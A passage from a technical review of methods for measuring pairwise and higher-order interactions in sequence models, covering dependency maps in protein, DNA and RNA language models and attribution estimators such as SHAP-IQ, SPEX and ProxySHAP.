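These results don't show that attention measures coupling better in general. Using known contacts to choose heads favours those that track contacts and leaves out the rest, whereas the Jacobian includes every dependence that affects the predictions. Two positions can depend on each other without touching, for instance because both help bind the same molecule. A contact test counts such a pair as an error even if the Jacobian has measured the model's coupling correctly. Attention is better for finding contacts quickly when a few structures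 are known, and the Jacobian is better for finding how the model's predictions depend on one another.

How well the head method works also depends on how the model was trained. In ProGen2-xlarge, which predicts each amino acid only from those before it, the averaged heads scored just 0.112. A version of the Jacobian based on internal activity scored even lower, at 0.056.

### Nucleotide dependency maps

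DNA and RNA models allow the same kind of measurement. In Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, the score for a pair is

eᵢⱼ = max |log₂ [odds(nⱼ = k | nᵢ = alternative) / odds(nⱼ = k | nᵢ = original)]|,

where nᵢ and nⱼ are the nucleotides at the two positions. The maximum is over the three alternatives at position i and the four possible nucleotides k at position j. A score of 3 means that some substitution at i multiplies or divides the odds of some nucleotide at j by eight. Like Deep Feature Interaction Maps, the method needs only three altered sequences per position, but it measures changes in the model's predictions of other nucleotides instead of changes in their attributions.

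The odds here compare k with the other three nucleotides combined, while the substitution at i replaces one particular nucleotide with another. The scores in the two directions can therefore differ even if the model has a consistent joint distribution. Position j also stays visible when the model predicts it, so the output isn't strictly a prediction from the other positions. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues use the larger of the two directional scores to predict contacts.

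Different biological features make different patterns in the resulting square matrix. A motif where a protein binds appears as a dense block on the diagonal, because changing any of its nucleotides affects the predictions for all the others. A long run of A's or T's makes a weaker pattern even when the model predicts it confidently, because the model can still predict the rest of the run after one nucleotide changes. In yeast, a score based on these blocks identified nucleotides in binding sites about as well as scanning with motifs derived from binding experiments, although the model had never been given binding data.

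RNA stems, where two stretches of a molecule pair up in opposite directions, appear as lines at right angles to the main diagonal. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues computed maps with RiNALMo, a language model of RNA, and compared them with known structures. The AUC for predicting base pairs was above 0.9 for most RNA families. For pseudoknots, in which a loop pairs with a stretch outside its own stem, it was 0.92 across 2,530 structures. For unusual contacts, the maps had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for a version of RiNALMo trained to predict ordinary base pairs. Specialised tools were still better at predicting ordinary base pairs.

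AUCs can be high here despite many false positives, because most pairs of nucleotides don't touch. An RNA of 396 nucleotides has 78,210 possible pairs but at most 198 simultaneous base pairs, so a cut-off that wrongly accepts 1% of the others would add about 780 false pairs. Stronger evidence comes from the bacterium *E. coli*, where the maps suggested four RNA structures that nobody had described, and chemical experiments on living cells supported all four.

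Some strong dependencies don't reflect contact or function. When a stretch of DNA appears twice, the model can use one copy to predict the other, which produces a line parallel to the diagonal. The model's design can also create them. Nucleotide Transformer, which predicts DNA in blocks of six nucleotides, shows six-by-six squares along the diagonal that don't correspond to any motif. Models trained only on human DNA failed to learn the structure of human transfer RNAs, while models trained on many species learned at least part of it.

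Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also averaged the effects of each substitution over all other positions. This average tracked measured changes in the activity of nine human promoters better than conservation scores from alignments did. However, Ye, Benegas and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* that a model that takes aligned genomes as input recognised disease-causing promoter variants better than SpeciesLM, the model family used for the promoter result. Both findings concern the importance of single positions, so they don't test the scores for particular pairs.

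### A second difference on a promoter score

Umarov, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ReFeaFi*, measured interactions on a separate output. ReFeaFi is a neural network that scores whether a stretch of DNA starts transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA. Its pair dependency map compares the change in score from removing two nucleotides together with the sum of the changes from removing each alone. If v is the score, N the full sequence and D the drop in score after a removal, the map contains

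D(i and j) − D(i) − D(j) = −[v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without both)].

The bracket is the second difference with all the other nucleotides in place. The minus sign follows from how Umarov and colleagues interpret the map, where negative values usually mark two nucleotides in the same motif. Suppose a motif adds 0.3 to the score only when both nucleotides are present. Removing either one, or both, lowers the score by 0.3, so the map shows 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, while the second difference is +0.3. Positive values in the map mean that removing both nucleotides lowers the score by more than the two separate removals combined, for example because one can partly make up for the loss of the other.

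In promoters, some of the strongest positive values linked the transcription start site with the TATA box, a well-known motif upstream of it. In enhancers, which boost transcription from a distance, the interactions were more evenly spread. This agrees with what biologists know about promoters, but some of the pattern could come from measuring interactions in probability rather than log-odds. ReFeaFi's final step converts its output into a probability that is usually very close to 0 or 1. If a promoter has log-odds of 6 and two elements each contribute 4, the map would show an interaction of +0.64, even though the elements' contributions simply add in log-odds.

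Umarov and colleagues also tested the binding motifs of JUND and BATF, two proteins that earlier studies had found to interact. The JUND motif interacted more strongly with the BATF motif than with random locations of the same length (p = 3 × 10⁻¹¹). Most random locations contain nothing important, so a comparison with other influential motifs would have been a harder test. Still, ReFeaFi's map measures what most readers want from an interaction score, which is the joint effect of two positions on a prediction about something else. Because the network has only one output to explain, the map also doesn't depend on a consistent joint distribution.

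### Hidden states and memorisation in RNA models

Teng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* that the categorical Jacobian is too noisy for RNA, where four nucleotides give each pair of positions only 16 values, compared with 400 for proteins. Their method, REDIAL, makes the same substitutions but records changes in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents each position inside the network. For StructRFM, an RNA model with 640 numbers per position, this gives 2,560 values per pair. REDIAL rescales the numbers so that a few large ones don't dominate, takes the Frobenius norm for each pair, symmetrises the result and applies the average product correction.

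Teng and colleagues measured noise by how clearly the scores split into two groups and how far their distribution was from a bell curve. REDIAL did better on both measures, but neither uses known contacts, so a method could do well by cleanly separating the wrong pairs. The dependency maps from RiNALMo also show that predictions over four nucleotides can identify RNA contacts well, though with a different model and a maximum in place of the norm. In proteins, Thorstenson found almost no difference between hidden states and logits, which scored 0.732 and 0.733 on ESM-2.

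Using hidden states also means that the log-odds identity no longer holds. The size of a change in a hidden state measures influence, and it can include information that never affects the model's predictions. REDIAL's scores aren't second differences of any quantity, though the method may still detect contacts well.

Teng and colleagues used REDIAL to investigate whether successful structure predictions depend on couplings. RhoFold+ predicts an RNA's three-dimensional shape using the language model RNA-FM. For TAR, a short piece of HIV RNA, a search for related sequences found only 19 exact fragments of TAR itself, and REDIAL found no couplings in RNA-FM. RhoFold+ still predicted the correct shape, with or without those fragments. The database of known structures contains many copies of TAR.

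The other RNA was rich in A and U and had no known relatives and no structure in the database. RhoFold+ predicted a straight strand with no base pairs, although earlier experiments and energy calculations indicate that it folds. The contrast strongly suggests that RhoFold+ had memorised TAR. Teng and colleagues chose the two cases to show this contrast and don't claim that the model always works this way.

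The evidence that the language models themselves memorise is less direct. Teng and colleagues estimate that RNA-FM and StructRFM can each store about 300 million bits, while the couplings of all known RNA families need only 8.8 million. The smaller figure assumes 4,300 families, 64 positions per family, two contacts per position, 16 values per contact and only one bit per value. More realistic precision would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Spare capacity shows only that the models could have memorised the couplings. Removing the first six of StructRFM's twelve layers had little effect on its contact predictions, which is better evidence that the model is larger than this task requires.

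StructRFM also predicted contacts better than RNA-FM for nearly all of 533 RNAs. StructRFM's training used predicted base pairs to decide which nucleotides to mask, so its success doesn't show that a model can learn the same couplings from sequences alone.

### Renaming the amino acids

Many researchers have concluded from the accuracy of protein contact maps that protein models learn coevolution, the tendency of positions to change together. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested this by renaming the amino acids. For example, they might turn every leucine into a lysine and every lysine into a tryptophan throughout a protein family. The renamed sequences make no biological sense, but their positions vary together exactly as before. Batra and Keluskar prove that two standard ways of fitting a Potts model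 must find the same contacts in the renamed alignment as in the original.

They then measured how many of a protein model's top L/2 predicted contacts remained after they renamed all 20 amino acids at random. In a milder version of the test, they exchanged 15 of the amino acids, and only within groups of chemically similar ones.

| Model | Share of contacts kept, random renaming | Share kept, renaming within similar groups |
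|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million parameters | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Potts model (inverse covariance) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The models were tested on different sets of at most nine proteins, but the pattern is clear. Making ESM-2 larger didn't help. After random renaming, 0.042 of the contacts remained with 8 million parameters and 0.035 with 3 billion. ESM-2's precision on the small protein ubiquitin also dropped, from 0.737 to 0.053, while the Potts model's stayed at 0.316.

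The number of altered positions can't explain the collapse. In the protein cytochrome c, the milder renaming changed 76 of 104 positions and kept 70% of the contacts, but random substitutions at the same 76 positions kept about 1%. Unfamiliar input is a more serious explanation, since the share of contacts a model kept correlated strongly with the probability it assigned to the renamed sequence. Batra and Keluskar reply that this probability stopped falling after six amino acids were renamed at random, while the share of surviving contacts continued to fall, from 35.4% to 1.5%.

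ESM-2 could have learned coevolution and still fail this test. It receives one sequence, which contains no information about how positions vary across a family, so any information it has about that variation must be stored in its parameters and tied to the original letters. Suppose a program had a library with a perfect Potts model for every protein family and used the input sequence to find the right one. It could not find the right model after the letters were renamed, so it would fail the test even though every coupling in the library came from coevolution. The comparison is also uneven because the Potts model is refitted to the renamed data and ESM-2 is not. An untrained network treats the letters as arbitrary symbols, so retraining ESM-2 on renamed proteins should restore its contact predictions, apart from random variation in training.

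MSA Transformer is the best evidence for Batra and Keluskar's view. It takes a whole alignment as input, so the renamed data still contain all the covariation that a Potts model uses. Yet it loses most of its contacts, so it can't be relying on covariation alone. The remaining 0.147 is still several times what chance would give for proteins of these lengths, about 0.01 to 0.03, so the model may use some covariation regardless of the letters.

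The renaming results therefore show that these models don't compute contacts from patterns of variation alone, as a Potts model does. The results don't rule out stored coevolution, and they fit well with Zhang and colleagues' account, in which ESM-2 recognises motifs and recalls their partners. Renaming destroys the motifs. Exchanging similar amino acids is milder and often leaves them recognisable, although in protein G it still left only 7% of the contacts. Training an alignment model on families with randomly renamed amino acids would be more informative, because covariation would then be the only evidence it could use.

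## Estimating interactions in long sequences

Protein and DNA models predict every position at once, so one run shows how a changed position affects all the others. A model that estimates the chance of readmission returns only one number per run, so measuring the interactions between its input events takes many more runs.

A sequence of n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ masked versions. With 200 events, there are 19,900 pairs, and each pair has 2¹⁹⁸ contexts, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹, because each of the other 198 events can be present or masked. Measuring every pair in just one context takes 20,101 runs: one with all the events, 200 with one event masked, and 19,900 with two masked. At a tenth of a second per run, that takes 34 minutes for one prediction. Measuring every triple as well would add 1.3 million runs.

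An analyst can reduce the number of events by treating each sentence, rather than each word, as an event. A text of 12 sentences has only 4,096 masked versions, so the analyst can run the model on all of them. However, this misses every interaction within a sentence, such as the one between "not" and "bad". Methods that keep words as events rely on assumptions about the model, give noisy estimates, or both.

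### Two contexts per pair

Archipelago, which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses two contexts to represent all the others. It measures a pair's second difference once with every other event present and once with every other event replaced, then averages the squares so that opposite signs can't cancel. In the three-event example used for the interaction indices, the second differences for A and B are 5 with C and 2 without it, so the pair scores (25 + 4)/2 = 14.5. The score is useful for ranking pairs, but it doesn't show the interaction's sign and is in squared units of the output.

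Archipelago next takes the highest-ranked pairs and merges any that share an event. If A interacts with B and B with C, the three become one set. Each set S gets the attribution v(S) − v(∅). The sets never overlap, which makes them easy to read. However, a word like "not" that interacts with several others can cause them to be merged into one large set, even if those other words don't interact with one another.

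Archipelago needs n² + n + 2 model runs, or 40,202 for 200 events. It can also miss interactions that depend on the rest of the sequence. Suppose kidney disease and ibuprofen have a joint effect only in patients who are dehydrated and not on dialysis, and a record contains all four events. When all other events are present, dialysis blocks the joint effect. When they are replaced, the effect is absent because the record no longer includes dehydration. Both second differences are zero, so Archipelago doesn't report the pair.

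### Sampling contexts

SHAP-IQ, by Fumagalli and colleagues, works with any model. An interaction index is a weighted sum of the model's outputs on all masked inputs. An output counts positively for a pair if the input contains both events or neither, and negatively if it contains exactly one. SHAP-IQ estimates this sum by running the model on a random sample of masked inputs and weighting each output to allow for how likely its input was to be drawn. Every run therefore contributes to the estimates for all 19,900 pairs.

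The disadvantage is noise, which grows with the size of the outputs rather than the size of the interactions. For the Banzhaf interaction index, each event is kept or replaced at random with equal probability, and the estimator averages the outputs after multiplying each by +4 or −4. If the outputs are all close to 10, the estimate for each pair is an average of numbers near +40 and −40. Its standard error is about 0.4 after 10,000 runs, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 640,000 runs. Subtracting 10 from every output first would leave the interactions unchanged. If the remaining outputs varied by about 1, the standard error after 10,000 runs would be about 0.04.

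KernelSHAP-IQ, a 2024 method from the same group, estimates the indices by weighted regression. It is usually more accurate, but it needs enough runs to determine all the unknown scores. For 200 events, there are 19,900 pair scores and 200 single-event scores. The open-source library shapiq includes these estimators and several others, such as SVARM-IQ, which reduces noise by sampling separately from different groups of contexts.

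Existing interaction methods can handle pairs in sequences longer than the limit of about 20 events given in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025). Thies and colleagues found that KernelSHAP-IQ, with enough runs, was the most accurate method on some datasets with 33 to 36 inputs. But as sequences grow, the number of pairs eventually makes regression impractical, and the number of triples does so much sooner.

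### A Fourier transform over masks

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for them without listing all the candidates. It uses a Fourier transform, which in this setting rewrites the outputs on all masked inputs as a sum of even-or-odd patterns. The coefficient for a set T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S), summed over all subsets S of the sequence.

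In other words, average the outputs, with a plus sign when the input contains an even number of the events in T and a minus sign when it contains an odd number. For T = AB in the three-event example, with the outputs in the order none, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC, ABC, this gives

F(AB) = (0 − 1 − 0 + 0 + 3 − 1 − 0 + 6)/8 = 0.875.

Multiplying F(AB) by 4 gives 3.5, the pair's Banzhaf interaction index. For a set of k events, the multiplier is (−2)ᵏ. Other indices combine several Fourier coefficients. The pair's Möbius coefficient, for instance, is 4 × [F(AB) + F(ABC)] = 4 × (0.875 − 0.375) = 2. Once an analyst has the large Fourier coefficients, they can compute any of the indices without running the model again.

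A search could also use Möbius coefficients, but they are sensitive to noise. The Möbius coefficient of a five-event set adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so their errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages outputs, which reduces the errors. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on Möbius coefficients failed in practice for this reason.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

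For 200 events there are 2²⁰⁰ coefficients. SPEX starts by sorting them into 256 bins:

1. Choose eight random sets of events. They can be combined in 256 ways, and each combination defines a mask.
2. Run the model on these 256 masks and take the Fourier transform of the outputs.
3. The result is 256 numbers, one per bin. Each number is the sum of all the coefficients in that bin. A coefficient's bin depends on whether its set shares an odd or even number of events with each of the eight random sets.

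If nearly all coefficients are close to zero, many bins will contain just one large coefficient. The total of each such bin gives that coefficient's approximate value but doesn't identify which pair of events it belongs to.

To identify the events in a coefficient's set, SPEX repeatedly picks a group of events, reverses their status in all 256 masks (replacing those that were present and restoring those that were missing), and runs the model again. If the coefficient changes sign, its set contains an odd number of events from that group; otherwise, the number is even.

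Asking about the events one at a time would take 200 groups, but asking about well-chosen groups of events takes far fewer. If the unknown set had only one event, eight groups based on the binary digits of its position would be enough, because eight digits can distinguish 256 positions. For larger sets, SPEX takes its groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code that engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy channels. Here the message is the list of events in the set, and the noise comes from the smaller coefficients in the same bin, which can cause wrong answers. In the standard setting, the basic decoder is guaranteed to succeed if the number of events plus the number of wrong answers is at most five, so it can recover a set of three events despite two wrong answers. SPEX also uses a decoder that gives less weight to uncertain answers and can sometimes correct more errors.

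SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent sortings. When it identifies a coefficient in one of them, it subtracts that coefficient from the matching bins in all three. A bin that held two large coefficients may then hold only one, which SPEX can decode. The search ends when no bin yields a new coefficient.

For 200 events, the BCH code requires 40 groups. With the original masks, this makes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs. The number of runs grows slowly with sequence length, reaching 43,008 for texts of about 1,000 to 2,000 words. SPEX can find interactions among up to about five events, and 200 events have 2.5 billion possible sets of five.

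### How much SPEX recovers

Kang and colleagues rebuilt the model's output from the coefficients that SPEX found and compared it with the real output on 10,000 new random masks per text. They measured the match with R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the reconstruction explains. The table shows results on film reviews for a version of DistilBERT trained to classify sentiment. Single-word scores leave some of the variation unexplained, and the last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of that remainder that SPEX explains.

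| Words in the review | R² with single-word Banzhaf scores | R² with SPEX | Share of the remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 78% |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 51% |
| 512–1,013 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 31% |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 29% |

SPEX clearly improves on single-word scores at every length. Its perfect result for the shortest reviews is less impressive because, for texts of up to 14 words, running every possible mask would take fewer runs than SPEX uses. For the longest reviews, SPEX still helps but leaves most of the interaction effects unexplained.

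The average number of coefficients that SPEX finds also falls with length, from 370 for the shortest reviews to 82 for the longest. Kang and colleagues take such low numbers as evidence that interactions are sparse, but the decline may be partly because SPEX misses more of the smaller effects in longer texts. R² also falls with length, and 82 coefficients are too few to cover the separate effects of 1,000 words.

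Regression does nearly as well as SPEX when listing every pair is feasible. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, order-2 Faith-Banzhaf scores reached 0.90 and Faith-Shap scores 0.82, compared with 0.93 for SPEX. SPEX's gains are less consistent for question answering with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting, adding or sorting, SPEX scored 0.67 for passages of 128 to 255 words, while the best single-word scores reached 0.43. For passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX scored 0.48 and single-word scores reached 0.44.

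HotpotQA, another question-answering dataset, marks which sentences contain the answer. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate models' mistakes. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, which removes any reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. Llama 3.2 did almost as badly, with an accuracy of 11.8%. For this model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause strain. Deleting that sentence raised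 accuracy to 20.8%, even though it gives a reason for the correct answer. This confirms that the sentence was lowering accuracy, but it doesn't test any particular interaction.

### Fitting boosted trees

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a set has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too.

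To test this, they ran SPEX on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, continuing until the reconstruction had an R² above 0.9. They then took the sets of events with the largest coefficients and removed one event at a time from each set. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. The test only covers inputs that SPEX could explain well, so it isn't clear how hierarchical the interactions are in other inputs.

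A model can have a Fourier hierarchy even if neither event has an effect of its own. In the model that outputs 1 only for records with both kidney disease and ibuprofen, neither event changes the output alone, but F is 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each single event and 1/4 for the pair. All four coefficients have the same magnitude, so this pure interaction is perfectly hierarchical. In XOR, by contrast, each event changes the output alone, but the only non-zero coefficients are 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for the pair.

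ProxySPEX exploits the hierarchy with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree predicts an output by asking a series of yes/no questions, in this case whether particular events are present. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A tree that asks about "not" and then about "bad" can represent their interaction. The procedure is as follows:

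1. Run the model on random masks that each keep about half the events.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the output from the mask.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the examples that Butler and colleagues examined.
4. If it improves predictions on held-out masks, refit the kept coefficients to the model's real outputs.

The trees are a surrogate, and the explanation describes the original model only as far as the trees imitate it. (The paper's conversion table gives the Banzhaf interaction index as −2F(T), which is correct only for single events. Kang and colleagues derive the correct multiplier, (−2)ᵏ for k events.)

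Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs for n events, or 3,058 to 12,230 runs for 200 events. They report that ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. Training the trees also takes time, so the overall speedup was smaller, about 3 times for DistilBERT and 5 times for the image–text model CLIP.

Across four datasets, including texts of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO, a regression that gives non-zero scores to only some single events. SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at the upper end of this smaller range of budgets.

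The trees work less well when interactions are not hierarchical. The fitting algorithm picks each question in a tree by how much it immediately improves the prediction. With XOR, asking about either event alone doesn't improve the prediction, so the algorithm has no basis for picking the right first question. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees perform poorly on functions that are sparse but not hierarchical. For an XOR rule like the log monitor's, SPEX would be the safer choice.

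### Reading interactions from the trees

Thies and colleagues see two problems with ProxySPEX. In May 2026, they introduced ProxySHAP, which also trains boosted trees on masked outputs but then proceeds differently.

The first problem is the Fourier step. A tree of depth d can have as many as 4ᵈ coefficients, or 65,536 when d is 8. ProxySPEX therefore drops the smallest coefficients, keeping enough to make up 95% of the sum of squares. Many small coefficients can still add up to a noticeable part of an index. On one insurance dataset, even a 99.9% cut-off discarded more than 48% of the coefficients.

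ProxySHAP avoids the Fourier transform by calculating the index from the leaves of the trees, the end points that contain the predictions. A leaf adds its value when certain events are present and certain others are absent. The index is linear, so a pair's score is the sum of the scores from the individual leaves. For the Banzhaf interaction index, a leaf contributes

± 4 × (leaf value) / 2^(number of events on its path)

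if both events of the pair are on the path, and nothing otherwise. The sign is positive if the leaf requires both events to be present or both to be absent, and negative if it requires one of each.

One small tree reproduces the three-event example exactly:

| Leaf | Value | Contribution to the pair AB |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0 | None, because B is not on the path |
| A present, B absent | 1 | −4 × 1/4 = −1 |
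| A and B present, C absent | 3 | 4 × 3/8 = 1.5 |
| A, B and C present | 6 | 4 × 6/8 = 3 |

The total is 3.5, as before. Other indices use different weights, but these still depend only on how many events the path requires to be present or absent and how many of them belong to the pair.

The calculation is exact for the trees and takes time proportional to their size. In tests, it was from 2 to more than 10,000 times faster than a calculation using Fourier coefficients, except in some cases with triples in very shallow trees. It can compute ten indices, including Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap.

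It also gives a score of zero to any pair that never appears on the same path. With 100 trees of up to 64 leaves and six questions per path, at most 96,000 pairs can have non-zero scores. For a dataset with 1,776 inputs, this is about 6% of all pairs, so the analyst can skip the rest.

Thies and colleagues also tried a linear surrogate with one term per event and one per pair. It was sometimes better than the trees, but it has the same problem as KernelSHAP-IQ, with 20,101 terms to fit for 200 events.

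### Correcting the surrogate

The other problem with ProxySPEX is that its scores describe the surrogate even when the surrogate is wrong. ProxySHAP can correct for this, again because the indices are linear:

index of the model = index of the trees + index of (model − trees).

The part in brackets is the residual, the error that the trees make on each masked input. The analyst already knows it for every mask in the sample, so SHAP-IQ can estimate its interaction index without further runs. Subtracting the trees' predictions works like subtracting 10 from every output, but is more useful. If the trees predict well, the residuals are small and cause little noise.

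The correction makes the method consistent, which means that it gives the exact index once the sample includes all 2ⁿ masks. With fewer masks, it can add more noise than it removes error. For the Shapley interaction index, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of a SHAP-IQ estimate is at most a constant times

M² × nᵏ⁻¹ / m

for interactions of k events, where k is at least 2, m is the number of runs, and M is the largest absolute output. When SHAP-IQ estimates the correction, M is the largest residual instead. For single events, log n replaces nᵏ⁻¹. Going from 20 events to 200 therefore requires 10 times as many runs to keep the same bound for pairs, and 100 times as many for triples.

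The growth comes from rare masks with very large weights. The proof assumes that the analyst first picks the number of events to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks the events at random. With 200 events, the chance that a mask keeps only events i and j is one in four million. To compensate, the estimate for that pair multiplies the mask's residual by 20,100. If the mask is in a sample of 10,000 runs, it alone adds about twice its residual to the pair's score. A sample of that size contains about 50 masks that keep only two events, so about 50 pairs get a large error. Masks that replace only two events cause similar errors.

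ProxySHAP doesn't quite meet the conditions of the proof because it uses the same masks to train the trees and to correct them. Trees usually make smaller errors on their training data than on new data, so the residuals may be smaller than the error that needs correcting. Using separate masks for each step would avoid this, but Thies and colleagues got worse results that way, presumably because each step then had fewer masks.

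They recommend using the correction mainly for sequences with fewer than 30 events. Longer sequences need many more than nᵏ⁻¹ runs, which in their experiments with medium-sized inputs meant more than 10,000. For pairs and the Shapley interaction index, the correction still helped with up to 90 inputs when the sample was large enough. For the Banzhaf interaction index, it stopped helping at about 35 inputs with 35,000 runs. For triples, it made results worse above 30 inputs, even with large samples.

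For a 200-event sequence, an analyst following this advice would normally leave out the correction. The scores are then exact for the trees but have no guarantee for the model, as with ProxySPEX. At this length, ProxySHAP's advantage over ProxySPEX is that it keeps small coefficients.

### The comparison on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ and two other sampling methods on 54 datasets. They explained 30 predictions from each and measured the squared error of the estimated indices relative to the size of the true ones. ProxySHAP had the lowest error in most cases, often by several orders of magnitude. The main exceptions were pairs in datasets with roughly 30 inputs and large samples, where KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better.

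These results are weak evidence about long texts. Of the 54 datasets, 46 consist of table rows, five of images, two of molecules and only one of text, with 14 words per input. The researchers needed the true indices to measure errors, and these are hard to compute for large inputs unless the model has a convenient structure. For 24 of the 25 datasets with more than 25 features per input, the model under study was itself a set of boosted trees, which gives a tree surrogate an advantage.

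The comparison may also be slightly unfair to ProxySPEX, which normally tunes its trees first. Thies and colleagues used default settings to give both methods the same trees. Tuning helped ProxySHAP a lot on datasets with more than 1,000 inputs, where it did much better with 2,000 trees and at most three questions per path than with the default of 100 trees and at most six. ProxySPEX did not improve with those settings, though, so a fairer comparison might not change the ranking.

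A test with CLIP is more relevant because CLIP is a neural network and the inputs were larger. The test used 200 image–caption pairs, each with about 60 to 72 events, made up of words and image patches. The true interactions are unknown, so the researchers added or removed events in the order determined by the scores and measured how quickly the output changed. With 1,000 to 100,000 runs, ProxySHAP did better than both ProxySPEX and the regression method originally designed for this task. Adding the correction made the computation take about ten times as long and didn't improve the scores.

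The table compares the cost of the methods for pairs in a sequence of 200 events.

| Method | What it relies on | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | Two contexts represent all the others | 40,202 |
| SHAP-IQ | A sample large enough to average out the noise | No fixed number, but often hundreds of thousands |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | Enough runs to determine every pair score | About 20,000 at the very least |
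| SPEX | Few large interactions | 31,488 |
| ProxySPEX | Few large interactions, mostly hierarchical | 3,058 to 12,230 |
| ProxySHAP without correction | Trees that predict the masked outputs well | No fixed number, with similar needs to ProxySPEX |

### When many interactions matter

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. SPEX's three sortings have 768 bins in total. If thousands of coefficients are of similar size, most bins contain several, the odd-or-even answers become unreliable, and the decoder finds few sets or none. Boosted trees degrade more gradually. They learn the strongest effects first and leave many weak interactions in the residual, and the correction can't recover these interactions reliably in a long sequence. SHAP-IQ uses plain sampling, which doesn't depend on sparsity, so it does no worse here than elsewhere, but it still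 needs a very large sample.

Whether interactions are sparse can depend on the scale of the output. Suppose a model's log-odds are a sum of separate effects from 200 events. The transform of the log-odds then has at most 201 non-zero coefficients, one for the empty set and one for each event. Converting the output to a probability makes nearly all 19,900 pairs interact, along with many larger sets. An analyst who can choose the scale can therefore make the search much easier by using log-odds.

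The analyst can check whether the assumption has failed by measuring R² on new masks. A low R² is a clear warning, but a high one doesn't guarantee that the pair scores are right, because single events usually explain most of the variation. In reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX raised R² by 0.19 over single-word scores and left 0.18 unexplained, so the effects it missed were about as large as the interactions it added.

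The random masks in this check also keep about half the events. For a 200-word text, nearly all of them keep between 80 and 120 words. A surrogate trained and tested on such masks may be inaccurate for the complete text, which matters most to the analyst. Converting its coefficients into Shapley interaction indices makes this problem worse because those indices give considerable weight to nearly empty and nearly complete sequences. ProxySHAP includes such sequences by sampling every mask size equally often.

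A further check is to measure the second difference of each reported pair directly, with all other events in place. This takes at most 151 model runs for the top 50 pairs. The second differences needn't equal the estimated indices, but a pair with a high score and a second difference near zero needs further examination. This check can't find interactions that the search missed.

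## Tests of whether reported interactions match the model

Running a model on new masks can show whether an estimated interaction is accurate, but not whether it reflects anything the model does with ordinary input. For a short sequence, an analyst can calculate an interaction index exactly, but a different baseline or index would give a different answer, and each answer is correct by definition. To choose between them, we would need an independent record of which events the network combines, and training doesn't produce one.

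People can't easily identify which interactions a model uses, because a faithful explanation of a model that relies on a shortcut would look wrong to them. Protein contacts are also a flawed reference, because they describe molecules rather than what a network does. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where they have good reason to think they know what the network does.

### Known formulas

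Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on data from formulas they wrote. Each record had ten random numbers, and its label was a weighted sum of 20 terms, each combining two of the numbers. The terms were products in one version of the test, and maxima, minima, cosines or tanh functions in others. A small network learned to predict the labels almost perfectly.

They then adapted a benchmark called remove-and-retrain. In the original version, researchers remove the inputs that a method ranks highest, train a new network on the remaining data, and measure how much worse it performs. This doesn't carry over directly to pairs. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄ and all four inputs are 1. Setting x₁ and x₂ to zero lowers the output by 2. Setting x₃ and x₄ to zero lowers it by only 0.1, even though they are the only pair that interacts.

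Janizek and colleagues therefore removed interactions from the labels instead of the inputs. In each record, they multiplied the label term for the pair that a method ranked highest by random noise, trained new networks, and repeated the process with the next pair. A faster rise in error indicates a better method. Integrated Hessians outperformed the plain Hessian, contextual decomposition and a method based on the network's weights for all five kinds of term, and did about as well as a sampled Shapley interaction index.

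This test measures how well a method's ranking matches the data rather than the network that the scores explain, because it uses the error of retrained networks. No network can predict the added noise, so the error of a well-trained one must rise by an amount that depends only on the label formula. Here, matching the data is nearly the same as matching the original network, because that network had learned the formula. If it had missed one of the 20 pairs, a method that correctly gave that pair a score of zero would have done worse on the test as a result.

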